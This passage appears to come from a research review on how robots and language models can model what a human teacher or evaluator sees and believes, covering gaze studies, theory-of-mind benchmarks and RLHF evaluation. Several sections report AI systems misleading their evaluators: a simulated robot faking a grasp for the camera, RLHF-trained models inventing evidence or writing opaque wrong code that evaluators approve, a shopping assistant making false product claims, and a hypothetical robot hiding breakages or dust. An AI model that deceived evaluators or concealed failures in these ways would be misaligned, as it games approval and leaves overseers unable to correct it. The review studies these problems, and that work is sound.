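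The differences between the two groups of people are large (p < 0.001 on every task), but perspective-taking may not explain all of them. One group watched a live teacher and then handled blocks, while the other looked at photographs and picked an image, which may have encouraged the second group to match what they saw. The marker task also depends on whose blocks they are rather than on who can see them.

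The peg task is the only one with a hidden object, and it provides the weakest evidence that Leonardo learns as people do. Only 6 of the 20 people who watched the teacher chose "fill all the holes", and 13 followed various other rules, some about number or spatial arrangement. Leonardo couldn't represent such rules, so it had fewer alternatives to the most popular choice.

The robot's test also took place in simulation. A person moved virtual blocks with a mouse, and Berlin and colleagues assumed the teacher saw what the virtual camera showed. Like Lang and colleagues' simulations with a known belief matrix, the test shows what a learner can do once it has the right perspective, but it doesn't show how well a robot can estimate that perspective from a real person's position and posture.

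### What teachers show with their hands

Berlin's thesis includes a second study, in which 72 people worked in pairs without speaking. In the tasks he analysed, the learner had to build a figure from blocks, and only the teacher knew which blocks were allowed. Berlin tracked the blocks and both people's heads and hands.

Teachers often pushed useful blocks towards the learner and pulled forbidden ones away. When a teacher moved a block at least 20 cm closer to the learner, the block was good 83% of the time and bad 5% of the time. When movements of any length towards the learner were counted, the block was good only 42% of the time and bad 32% of the time. If the teacher moved a block within five seconds of the learner moving it, the block was bad 68% of the time.

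Berlin then had Leonardo's software learn from these two cues in recordings of 30 pairs. It identified both of the teacher's rules in 70% of the recordings for one figure and 33% for the other, compared with 87% and 13% for the human learners. The comparison favours the robot because it considered only rules about colour or rules about shape, while the people could consider anything.

These cues don't require a model of the teacher's view, but they provide evidence about it. A teacher who picks up a block has almost certainly noticed it, whereas a teacher with a clear line of sight to it may not have. A teacher who does nothing is harder to interpret. Berlin observed that learners often seemed to treat it as approval when the teacher watched and didn't intervene. That is reasonable for a block the teacher was watching, but if a barrier hid the block from the teacher, the lack of a response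 isn't evidence of approval or disapproval.

### Using gaze to infer what matters

An eye tracker can measure what a teacher looks at, not just what is in front of them. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019), Saran, Thomaz and colleagues asked 20 people to wear eye-tracking glasses while teaching a robot two household tasks. People demonstrated each task both with their own hands and by moving the robot's arm. Technical problems reduced the usable data to 16 people per task.

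In one task, people put a ladle between a yellow bowl and a red plate. Sometimes they were told to put it to the right of the bowl, and sometimes to the left of the plate. The ladle ended up in the same place either way, so its position didn't reveal which instruction the person was following. A robot needs to know which instruction it was to repeat the task after someone has moved the bowl. On average, people looked longer at the object named in their instruction, so their gaze provided a clue.

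Saran and colleagues added this clue to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function R from demonstrations D. The gaze data G changed which reward functions the learner favoured before it considered the demonstrations:

P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R | G)

The last term penalises a reward function for giving more weight to one object than to another that the teacher looked at for longer. The penalty is the longer looking time divided by the shorter. If a teacher looks at the plate for three seconds and the bowl for one, a reward function that gives more weight to the bowl gets a penalty of 3, and one that gives more weight to the plate gets none.

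They tested the learned rewards on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate, and measured how far the robot's placement fell short of the best possible reward. Using gaze reduced this loss by an average of 67.4% with five demonstrations by hand, and by 53.7% with five demonstrations in which people moved the robot's arm. People who moved the arm kept glancing at its gripper, which may have made their gaze less informative. In the demonstrations by hand, the loss fell from 0.678 to 0.046 for the bowl instruction, but only from 0.036 to 0.021 for the plate instruction.

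Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used gaze to train neural networks on recordings of people playing 20 Atari video games. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. They added a second loss for gaze:

total loss = (1 − α) × usual loss + α × gaze loss

gaze loss = sum over image regions of g × ln(g / f)

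Here g is the share of the person's gaze that falls on a region, f is the share of the network's activity there, and α sets how much gaze counts. If the person looks only at the ball and 10% of the network's activity is there, the gaze loss is 2.3. If that share rises to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7. Regions where the person didn't look add nothing to the sum, because they may still matter. Saran, Zhang and colleagues point out that people can pay attention to something without looking at it, or rely on their memory of it.

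With 15 minutes of recorded play, gaze raised scores by an average of 95% for a network that copied people's actions. The average gain was 390% for T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from ranked recordings, but the standard error was 204 percentage points and scores improved in only 15 of the 20 games, so a few games probably account for much of the average.

Gaze may help partly by making the network less likely to rely on misleading clues. Saran, Zhang and colleagues printed the player's previous action on the screen, which can lead a network to repeat that action instead of responding to the game, a problem known as causal confusion. Printing the action lowered average scores by 47.8% without gaze and by 34.0% with it. *GABRIL* (2025) also uses gaze to counter causal confusion.

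Gaze can also make learning worse. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) had eight people move cutlery with their own hands and with three robotic devices. When people used a device with two robot arms, the second of which copied the movements of the first, they looked more at the gripper and less at the cutlery and where it had to go.

Ishida and colleagues then trained robots with gaze data from each device and tested them with distracting objects on the table. The robot picked up a fork in 19% of trials when it had learned without gaze, and in 69% when it had learned with gaze from people using their own hands. It never succeeded when it had learned with gaze from people using the paired arms. Each figure comes from only 16 trials, but the differences are large. Gaze from the paired arms may have failed because a robot already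 knows where its own gripper is and learns little from gaze at it, or because gaze spread over several objects is harder to predict.

Most of these methods use where the teacher looks to infer what matters for the task, rather than what the teacher knows. The two uses can conflict. Suppose an owner never looks at a broken cup because the sofa hides it. The looking time for the cup is zero, so Saran and colleagues' formula gives an infinite penalty to any reward function that weights the cup more than something the owner did look at, such as the rug. The learner would conclude that the cup matters less than the rug. A learner that models the owner's view would conclude only that the owner didn't see the cup. Looking times are therefore a reasonable guide to interest only for objects the teacher could see.

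Other recent work may make attention data easier to obtain. *GazeAct* (2026) is a dataset of manipulation tasks with human gaze annotations. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) needs no extra human annotation because it uses a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, to map the important parts of an image. Such a map may show a robot which objects are relevant, but not what a particular teacher noticed.

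### In view, looked at and understood

Whether a teacher knew about an event depends on whether it was in their line of sight, whether they looked at it, and whether they understood it.

Suppose the broken cup was in the owner's line of sight with probability 0.9. If it was, the owner looked at it with probability 0.5, and an owner who looked understood that the robot had broken it with probability 0.8. As before, the probability that the owner cares starts at 0.5, and the probability of a "good" press is 0.1 from an owner who cares and knows, and 0.9 from any other owner.

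| The learner assumes the owner knew if | Probability that the owner knew | Probability that the owner cares, after "good" |
|---|---|---|
| The cup was in the line of sight | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| The owner looked at the cup | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| The owner looked and understood | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Most of the error in this example comes from assuming that the teacher attends to everything in their line of sight. If a crack looked like a scratch, the main error could be assuming that the teacher understood what they were attending to.

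Leonardo's cone estimates only the teacher's line of sight, and its model of the teacher then treats everything in the cone as known. An eye tracker measures where a person looks, but neither method measures what the person understands. Berlin similarly distinguishes a person's head pose, which a camera can observe, from the person's intention to emphasise a particular object, which is a mental state. Ishida and colleagues cite research showing that where people look doesn't determine what they are thinking. People may look at a cup to locate it, to guide a hand towards it or to check its condition.

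The last row of the table could still underestimate what the owner knew, because the owner may have heard the cup break without looking at it.

Breazeal and colleagues give an example of a misunderstanding unrelated to visibility, in which a teacher tries to twist a control that has to be pushed. They suggest that a robot able to model this mistake could learn to push the control, even if it had never seen anyone do so. Leonardo's filter wouldn't detect the mistake, because the teacher can see the control. The robot would need a model of how the teacher thinks the control works, like the internal models that Reddy and colleagues inferred from people's actions.

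### What small scenes leave untested

These experiments used a few objects that were easy to tell apart. Saran and colleagues identified what people were looking at by finding the main colour within 100 pixels of the gaze point, which worked because every object had a different colour. On a crowded kitchen counter, the same circle might contain a cup, a spoon and part of a plate.

The chance of a mistake about visibility also grows with the number of objects. If a robot is right about each object 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all four buttons in 81% of scenes, but about all of 100 objects in only 0.6%. One mistake may be enough to spoil a rule about "every" object. If Leonardo wrongly inferred that the teacher could see a blue button, it would conclude that the teacher had left that button off on purpose.

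Leonardo's visibility test applied to whole objects. If a teacher can see a cup but not the crack on its far side, a robot that marks the whole cup as visible would assume the teacher knows about the crack.

The lessons were also short. Saran and colleagues' demonstrations lasted from less than two seconds to about seven minutes, so teachers had little time to forget. Leonardo's model of the teacher has the same kind of memory as the robot, so over several weeks it could include things the teacher had forgotten.

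Neither Saran and colleagues nor Ishida and colleagues report asking people what they had noticed, so their data can't show how often a teacher looks straight at something without noticing it.

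## Studies of human evaluators and of changing what they see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object without grasping it. This looked like a real grasp because the flat picture gave the evaluators few clues to depth. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

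The lines changed what the evaluators could see but not how the learner interpreted their choices. A learner that modelled the camera's view could have discounted approval of a fake grasp, but it would still have had no evidence that a real grasp was better. With the lines, the evaluators could see which grasps were fake and mark them down.

This is a single case, and OpenAI does not say how many clips the evaluators misjudged. The same method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. A backflip is easy to recognise and hard to fake on camera, so a limited view probably did little harm there.

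### Evaluators with a full view and little time

People can also misjudge work they can see in full if they don't have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often this happens and whether RLHF makes it worse.

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write tests and run the program. The researchers took the correct answers for the reading task from people who had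 no time limit, and used about 34 tests per problem to determine whether the programs were correct.

They compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and one to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

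| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

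The models' accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong outputs. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the top row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the reason. Evaluators earned twice as much for a correct verdict on the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before it (558 seconds compared with 540). After RLHF, the reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program from before training passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read,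 and evaluators could quickly find its mistake.

A learner that knew these error rates could work out how much an approval is worth. If evaluators approve 70% of correct answers both before and after RLHF, then with the Chatbot Arena reward, an approval before RLHF multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.70 / 0.467, or about 1.5. After RLHF the factor is 0.70 / 0.702, or about 1, so approval is almost no evidence of correctness. A model of the evaluator fitted before training would therefore overrate approval afterwards, even though the evaluators' skills hadn't changed, and would need new data as the learner's behaviour changed.

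### Did RLHF cause the increase?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code for these experiments and found serious problems. During RLHF, the reward model for the reading task saw the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut the passages so short that, according to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the question. In Chandna et al.'s own runs, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

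They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, though it had fallen in their repeat of the original experiment. The missing passages explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but they don't fully explain the original result. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have made a difference.

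The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole passage either. They reply that those judges had other aids and that the 2024 paper doesn't mention this choice. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They didn't retrain the programming model, test the other reading reward or repeat the study with people.

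Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least for the reading task. They agree that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. The criticism doesn't affect the study's findings about the evaluators. Even before the models were trained with RLHF, the evaluators approved 41–47% of their wrong answers and 30% of their wrong programs, as the last column of the table shows. These models had about seven billion parameters and were much weaker than today's leading systems. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to find.

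### What teachers believe about the learner

A teacher has beliefs about what the learner knows, and these can be wrong. Suppose an owner has shown a robot where the cups go but not where the glasses go. The owner may not care about the glasses, or may think the robot already knows where they go.

With the same probabilities as for the broken cup, a robot that assumes the owner realises what the robot doesn't know will lower its probability that the owner cares about the glasses from 0.5 to 0.10. If the owner actually thinks the robot knows this, the probability should stay at 0.5.

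In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people believe about a robot as they watch it learn. They first interviewed nine people, then showed 34 others six videos of simulated robots learning by trial and error. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. After each video, people described the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

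In a study by Hilpert and colleagues, people's estimates of how much the robot had learned rose over time, as its performance did, but their explanations were less accurate. Someone might say that a robot had "memorized" the dangerous squares, or that it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible even though its reward didn't include safety. Only eight of 1,105 statements mentioned the kind of machine learning the robots used. An owner who thinks a robot remembers the vase may interpret a second collision as carelessness and punish it more harshly. The study included only observers and didn't measure this possible effect on feedback.

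Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tried to correct such beliefs by having the learner show what it expects. Each time the teacher picks up an object, the learner predicts where the teacher will put it. It combines the predictions of all the reward functions it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 0.7 to "put objects in the nearest bin" and 0.3 to "put objects in the bin of the same shape". If the two rules point to different bins, it moves or looks towards the nearest one, at 70% of its top speed to show how confident it is. A teacher who wants the object in the other bin can see that the learner needs more examples of that kind.

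In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects that lay in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught the task once without signals and then once with them. The effect depended on the learner:

| Learner | Effect of the signals on what it learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate of what it had learned |
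|---|---|---|
| No initial preference between rules | None | More accurate for both rings |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | Better | No clear change |
| Unable to represent shape | Worse | More accurate for the outer ring |

In the last row, teachers saw that the learner was getting the outer ring wrong and kept giving it examples, which couldn't help because the learner had no concept of shape. The teachers eventually realized from the signals that it couldn't learn the rule.

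Huang and colleagues then tested the learner with the strong initial preference on a real robot, which signalled by turning its head. Only nine of the 17 participants realised that the robot was looking at the bin it expected them to use. The rest thought it was watching them pick up the object, or nodding. The robot learned more with the signals only when it was taught by the nine who understood them. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the head movement varied with the robot's confidence. Because the lesson with signals always came second, practice may have contributed to the improvement, although practice alone should also have helped the people who misunderstood the signals.

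A signal from the learner can therefore create another false belief. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) proposes a learner that allows for this by modelling what the teacher believes about it. In the paper's card game, a person sorts cards into piles by a secret rule, and the robot comments after each card. The robot estimates how rationally the teacher interprets its comments and how rational the teacher thinks it is. It also states its confidence in words, such as "I think reds belong in Pile 1". If the teacher keeps playing red cards after the robot has learned the rule for red, the robot can infer that the teacher doesn't know it has learned the rule, and tell them.

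Callaghan and colleagues describe the method and plan tests with simulated and real teachers, but report no results. Since people ignored the speed of a robot's head, stating confidence in words seems a sensible change. Their user study could test whether the more elaborate model of the teacher adds anything to plain statements of confidence.

### Telling a driver about hidden cars

An assistant can also tell people about relevant things they can't see. In *MIRROR*, Chen, Fong and Soh (2022) built one for people driving a simulated car in dense fog. Its sensors detected other cars, and it could highlight a car on the display or mention it aloud.

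To choose what to report, the assistant needs an estimate of what the driver can see. Chen and colleagues' system gets one in three steps:

1. It learns to drive by itself, which gives it a model of the road and of sensible driving.
2. It adds adjustable parts to a copy of this model. One part filters out distant objects, and another allows for differences in driving style. It adjusts them until the copy predicts what the driver did on six foggy drives without help.
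3. It uses both models to simulate what would happen after each possible message, and picks messages that improve the driving enough to justify the distraction.

In a study with 21 people, drivers had significantly fewer collisions with this assistant than with one that predicted their actions by imitating their past driving. They also had fewer collisions than with no assistant, but they always drove without help first, so practice may explain some of that difference.

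In simulations, the imitating model predicted people's actions best, but it was worse for choosing messages. Reward learning could have the same problem. A model can predict a teacher's behaviour well without representing what the teacher sees, and it may then fail if that view changes.

Chen and colleagues also tested their assistant with the aim of an earlier method, Assistive State Estimation, which chooses what to show so that the person's beliefs match the assistant's as closely as possible. With this aim, the assistant communicated more than five times as much as it did with its original aim, without significantly improving the driving. Drivers called it distracting and complained of useless information, such as repeated reports that there was no car behind them. But a few people found the original version too quiet, because they couldn't tell whether it was still working.

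These results concern assistance with a known goal. The system could work out which cars mattered because the drivers' goal was to avoid collisions. A learner that is still inferring what its teacher wants doesn't have this information.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

People giving feedback lack some information because it concerns the future. A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant about buying a television can say whether the conversation was pleasant, but not yet whether the television is any good. *RLHS* describes a method that simulates what happens next before asking for feedback.

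Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting the customer's requirement, but the assistant's praise has convinced the customer that the chance is 90%. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gives a good rating. A simulator that uses the real chance gives an average outcome of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The assistant can raise the customer's estimate by exaggerating. It can't raise the simulator's estimate this way as long as the simulator's predictions don't depend on what the assistant said, although those predictions can still be wrong.

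In the main experiments, a large language model played both the customer and the simulator. When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant learned to make false claims, for example that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Satisfaction rose during training, but the real benefit to the customer fell below zero. When trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, the assistant improved both satisfaction and real benefit.

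The researchers then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the assistant twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Benefit was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $400 when the cheapest was $300 scored 0.75.

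| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is almost the same for both assistants. People who rated them straight after the conversation had no way of knowing which one was giving bad advice.

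This is a large gain, but the setting was favourable. Each product either met a single stated requirement or didn't, and the simulator had access to the true features. In the study with people, those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so an assistant that falsely told them no product was suitable would have received the same rating both times. A simulator can only show the consequences it includes, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated chains of events.

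### Good and bad reasons to withhold information

An assistant that chooses what a person sees can sometimes help them by leaving things out. Chen and colleagues' assistant didn't mention a green car that was irrelevant to the driver's next move, and the evaluator in the NumPy example would rather not read a long report about a successful installation.

A learner could even hide something to get clearer feedback. Suppose it wants to know whether an owner minds broken cups, and it shows the owner two recordings, one with a clean floor and a broken cup and the other with a dusty floor and an intact cup. The owner's choice is hard to interpret if the learner doesn't know how much the owner values a clean floor. If the learner crops both recordings to show only the cup, the choice depends on the cup alone. The cropped view is also easier to model than the view from the armchair, because the learner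 knows exactly what it has removed.

Control over what evaluators see is dangerous in a learner trained to win approval. The learner may hide its failures, as Lang and colleagues showed. A cleaning robot, for example, might wait until its owner looks away to sweep dust under the rug.

A learner can also withhold information the owner wants even if it isn't rewarded for approval. Suppose a report of a breakage is worth 4 to an owner who cares about cups, but reading it takes attention worth 0.1 to any owner. If the learner thinks there is an even chance that the owner cares, the report is worth 2 on average, so the learner makes it. If feedback the owner gave while their view was blocked has reduced that probability to 0.02, the report is worth only 0.08, which is less than the attention it takes, so the learner says nothing. The owner then never finds out about the breakage and can't correct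 the learner's mistake.

The owner can't easily tell these cases apart, since they hear nothing whether the robot has left out a harmless crumb or a broken cup. One safeguard is for the robot to include the value of the owner's reaction when it decides what to report. In this example, a reaction that improved the robot's later behaviour by as little as 0.02 would justify the report. Another safeguard is to have someone check a few events that the robot didn't report.

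### Adding a few informed judgements

Such checks take longer than ordinary feedback, so developers might combine a few of them with many quick judgements. Suppose an evaluator needs one minute to judge an installation from its log and 20 minutes to inspect it fully. Ten hours would be enough for 600 judgements from logs, 30 full inspections, or a mix of 300 judgements from logs and 15 full inspections.

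In the three-outcome installation example, 600 judgements from logs would not show whether evaluators prefer clean success or success with hidden errors. With β at 1 and a difference of 2 between the returns, each informed choice of clean success multiplies the odds that evaluators prefer it by about 7.4, so three in a row give odds of about 400 to 1. The 300 judgements from logs would still be useful for everything the log shows.

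The inspections help only if they include the kind of error that judgements made without an inspection miss. If hidden errors occur in 1% of installations, 15 randomly chosen inspections have only a 14% chance of including one. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 inspections. Developers would therefore need to choose installations likely to contain hidden errors, or introduce such errors on purpose.

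Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that informed feedback helps. They also trained models with rewards based on the correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. However, this training required a correct answer for every question, so the result doesn't show how well a small share of informed judgements would work.

### When to model the view and when to improve it

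Showing teachers more information can't change feedback they have already given. If a developer has a year of stored ratings, asking the evaluators to rate everything again may cost as much as the original work. A model of what they saw can at least keep the learner from treating all of those ratings as fully informed. Once the model exists, applying it to each rating takes little effort, but a mistake in it can bias the interpretation of every rating in the same direction.

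If an owner can never see behind the sofa, even a learner that models the owner's view well still has to show the owner the breakage or ask about it. Improving an evaluator's view can take little work. OpenAI added white lines once and they helped with every later clip, but somebody first had to notice that evaluators were misjudging depth.

More information also doesn't guarantee better judgements. In Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators could read and run the whole program, yet they approved nearly half of the incorrect programs the model wrote after RLHF. They lacked time, and perhaps the skill to know which tests to write. Showing them the other tests in the set would have helped more than showing them the code again. If nobody recorded an event, or if no available evaluator can understand it, neither approach is enough on its own.

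The two approaches work best together when a learner has to decide which events to show. A rough model of the teacher's view is enough to pick out events that the teacher probably missed and might care about. If the model is wrong about an event, the owner wastes a minute looking at a cup they had already seen. The same error would do more harm if the learner used the model to reinterpret the owner's feedback without asking.

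## Tests of whether language models can infer an evaluator's perspective

Engineers can rarely write down what an evaluator saw and believed, but a language model might be able to estimate it. Lang and Forré proposed reading the estimate from a network's activations. A simpler option is to describe the situation to the model and ask it for an estimate.

### A latte and three kinds of question

Researchers usually test theory of mind in language models with short stories. In an example from *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. A man then replaces the milk with oat milk without her seeing, and a customer gets the drink. The model has to say what kind of latte the woman thinks the customer got.

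A reader can ask three questions about this story: whether the woman could see the swap, what she believes is in the cup, and what she will say if the customer asks about the milk (and whether it would be fair to call her a liar). In Cederborg and Oudeyer's scheme, the first two belong to V (from world to belief) and the third to Ω (from belief to signal). A person also presses "good" because of a belief, so a learner needs to answer the same three questions about that feedback.

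Some tests include video as well as text. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used two of them, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, but converted the video and text into a single text before any model answered. These scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can tell from footage what a person could see.

### Knowing that Mary is unaware

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests separately whether a model can infer what a person knows and whether it can use that to predict and judge what the person does. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable. The story never mentions what Mary sees, so the model has to work out that nobody can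 see into the can.

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which a later version of the paper added:

| Model | Is the person aware? | What will the person do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
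| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

There don't seem to be published SimpleToM scores for the frontier models of 2026. These models may well do better, but that isn't guaranteed, since GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both of the harder questions.

The scores below 50% show a consistent mistake. GPT-4o tends to judge people as if they knew everything in the story. In another item, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even when it reasoned step by step.

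Suppose an assistant hides an installation error, and an evaluator who has read only the log marks the job as good. A model like GPT-5 would usually recognise that the evaluator didn't know about the error, but might still call the approval unreasonable. A learner that relied on this verdict could conclude that the evaluator is careless or doesn't mind hidden errors. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) warn in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that systems that assess human conduct in this way would penalise people for outcomes nobody in their position could have foreseen.

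Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness fixes part of the problem. When Gu and colleagues included that answer in the next prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A learner could easily add this reminder to every question it asks.

The scores in the first column of the table may also overstate the models' understanding. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100%. The very small Llama-3.2-1B got 91.8% on this question and the larger Llama-3.2-3B only 62.1%, which suggests that the question doesn't measure understanding alone. A learner also has to recognise when an evaluator did see the problem. If it discounted every approval, it would learn nothing from the approval of an owner who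 watched the cup break and didn't care.

The same design makes improved scores hard to interpret. When Saxena and colleagues gave GPT-oss-20B solved examples from other scenarios, its judgement score rose to 42.2%, from 3.1% with no help. They acknowledge that their results can't show whether the model learned to consider the person's knowledge or just learned that the answer is usually "reasonable".

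They also found that help can improve a model's answers to one question while worsening its answers to another. With a solved example from the same scenario, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 28.9% to 66.0% on behaviour but dropped from 26.2% to 14.0% on judgement. Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% on judgement for the same model without help. The two unaided judgement scores may differ because one team let the model write its answers and the other compared the probabilities it gave to each option. Either way, a single score for a small model on this test isn't very informative.

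### Finding the facts that someone missed

When SimpleToM asks whether a person is aware of something, the question includes the specific fact they may have missed. A learner with a long log would have to find such facts itself.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this. Models read 895 stories, listed what each character believed, and labelled each belief, for example as true or false and as private or shared. The best model scored 61.63% for its lists, on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and wrong ones, and the best labelling accuracy was 85.95%. Models had particular trouble working out which characters had access to which information.

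So models do nearly perfectly when asked whether Mary knows about the mould, but much worse when they have to work out for themselves who knows what. The second result is more relevant to reward learning, but the scores are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference answers. A model could lose points for a correct belief that Claude had missed. Bawatneh and colleagues chose Claude by comparing models on 21 stories annotated by people.

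Bawatneh and colleagues also describe earlier research in which models could identify what a character perceived but still struggled to infer the resulting belief.

### Removing what the character doesn't know

Wilf and colleagues' method, SimToM, uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model lists the events the character knows about. The second contains only those events and the original question. In the latte story, the second prompt omits the swap, so whole milk is the only milk it mentions.

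The models of 2023 did much better when the parts of a story that a character didn't know about were filtered out before the question was asked. GPT-4's accuracy on the false-belief questions of a benchmark called ToMi rose from 25.5% to 87.75%. The two steps needed separate prompts, though. GPT-3.5 scored 81.0% with two prompts but 58.75% when one prompt asked for both steps, which was worse than with no filtering. When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5 scored 96%.

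Software that shows an evaluator a log already has a filtered version of events, because it has a record of what it displayed. This makes part of the learner's task easier than the benchmark task. The hard part is estimating what the evaluator noticed and understood in the log, which a model given SimToM's first prompt has to do with little information.

Filtering also can't add a false belief that has no source in the story. If the owner thinks the cat broke the cup but the story never mentions a cat, deleting the robot's accident won't supply that belief. Wilf and colleagues ran into a related problem with 30 questions about real-life situations, such as why someone hadn't answered a message. GPT-3.5 sometimes inferred a plausible reason from a passing mention of studying, and sometimes made up its premise.

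### Combining a language model with Bayes' rule

Zhang and colleagues' system, AutoToM, gives the language model smaller questions and combines the answers with Bayes' rule. To infer a belief from an action, it uses this formula:

P(belief | state, action) ∝ sum of P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief | old belief, observation) × P(observation | state) × P(old belief) × P(goal)

The sum runs over the possible old beliefs, observations and goals. Baker and colleagues' model of the student and the food trucks has much the same structure, but they had to specify the possibilities by hand. In AutoToM, a language model proposes the possibilities and estimates each probability separately, so it never has to judge the whole situation at once. To estimate P(action | belief, goal), it considers what someone with that belief and goal would do, so it is always given the belief, as with Gu and colleagues'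 reminder.

The system also selects which variables to include. In one story, a florist named Kavya doesn't know that a monkey has damaged some roses, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM starts with only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. This gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. It then adds her action and her goal. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

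Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4o, with accuracy in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4o alone | With SimToM | With AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 47.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 |

Filtering helped on three tests and hurt on two, while AutoToM helped on all five. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures measure the benefit of the structure rather than what a current system would score. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM still sometimes proposes irrelevant possibilities, misjudges the probabilities of similar ones, or leaves out a relevant variable.

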